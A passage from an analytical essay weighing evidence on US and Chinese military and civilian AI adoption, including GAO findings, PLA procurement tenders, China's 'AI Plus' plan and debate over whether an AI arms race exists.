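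These findings are good evidence that adoption has moved faster than oversight, but not that Hegseth's January 2026 order to speed up caused this. The GAO finished its survey in August 2025, five months before the order, and attributed the council's long break to competing work, including work on a generative AI toolkit. For the most part, the department had failed to finish building safeguards, rather than dropping working ones under pressure. But the January strategy changes what the findings mean, because it says that responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that limit lawful military applications.

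### What Chinese military tenders show

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI model that anyone could download and run. In October, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from that year in which parts of China's People's Liberation Army mentioned DeepSeek. Only one mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

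A tender invites suppliers to bid, so it shows what a unit wants but not whether it received a working product. Contract awards are somewhat better evidence. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that many of the regular winners were private firms from outside the traditional arms industry. The PLA is therefore buying from a wide range of firms, but the notices can't show how many soldiers use the products or how well they work. The most sensitive purchases may never appear in public notices.

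Another CSET study, by Sam Bresnick in 2024, found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI systems. The PLA has also not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data and few officers with combat experience.

Corruption and political control add to these problems. Li Shangfu, who once ran the PLA's equipment purchasing, lost his post as defence minister in 2023, and the Communist Party later expelled him for bribery. By early 2026 Xi Jinping had removed or placed under investigation five of the six generals he appointed to the top military commission in 2022. Officers in such a system may buy AI to show loyalty, and they have good reason not to report its failures. American controls on chip exports also make computing power harder to obtain. These problems suggest that the PLA's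 purchases will make its adoption of AI look more advanced than it is, though they don't prove that adoption is slow.

### Civilian government

China has set much more ambitious targets for civilian use. In August 2025 its government published the "AI Plus" plan, which calls for intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach over 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The plan does not clearly specify how officials should measure penetration, so a phone with an AI assistant and a factory reorganised around AI could both count.

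Some local governments had already adopted AI quickly. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 DeepSeek-based "AI employees" for tasks such as checking documents. Hospitals moved quickly too, and at least 300 had begun using DeepSeek's models by that spring. An article in the medical journal *JAMA* asked whether this was "too fast, too soon". It warned that the models could give convincing but wrong advice and that hospitals running them on their own computers might not secure them properly.

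This is perhaps the best evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no country was rushing to adopt AI haphazardly. But national rivalry was only one possible cause. Others were that the model was free, hospitals could keep patient data on their own computers, and local leaders wanted to look modern. The Chinese authorities also restricted adoption in the same year that they encouraged it. Hunan province banned AI from automatically writing prescriptions. National guidance in October 2025 told government offices to keep classified information out of the models, discouraged county governments from building their own systems, and warned officials against adopting AI just for show.

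US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, more than double the year before, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). These include robots that answer taxpayers' phone calls and models that choose which tax returns to audit. Most civilian agencies have no foreign rival, so cheaper and better models probably explain much of this growth. The same is likely true of GenAI.mil.

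Brookings found that a few large agencies accounted for most federal AI use, and that staff shortages, caution, purchasing rules and a lack of funding held others back. Government cuts worsened some of these problems. The tax service, for instance, lost 63 employees who had been working on AI. The White House has called for winning the AI race, but its 2025 rules still require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. The GAO found that four agencies, including the Defense Department, did not require staff to record what they had learned from buying AI, so offices may repeat each other's mistakes.

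### An arms race or a contest of adoption?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the United States and China were not in an AI arms race. In an arms race, rivals push each other into unusually rapid increases in military spending. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. One estimate put China's spending at $1.6 billion a year or more, also less than 1% of its official defence budget. Like Horowitz, Scharre compared AI to electricity. On this view, the country that adopts AI best gains the advantage, even if its rival has the same models.

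Spending has since risen, though the figures are not directly comparable. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3% of its total request. For 2027 it reportedly requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, almost 4% of a total of about $1.5 trillion. Much of that money would buy drones and equipment instead of AI, and Congress had not approved it by early December. China publishes no comparable total.

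A share of 4% is still small, but a fourfold rise in one year is much closer to Scharre's description of an arms race than spending in 2020 was. If Congress approves the money and China responds with a similar increase, his conclusion about spending will need revising. His point about adoption would still hold, because an army can buy drones much faster than it can train people to use them well.

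Scharre warned that the competition could be dangerous even without an arms race, because armed forces that spend little on AI could still cut testing to field it before their rivals. The missing safeguards can be cheap. For example, the Pentagon's responsible-AI division could have filled its empty posts by paying seven more salaries.
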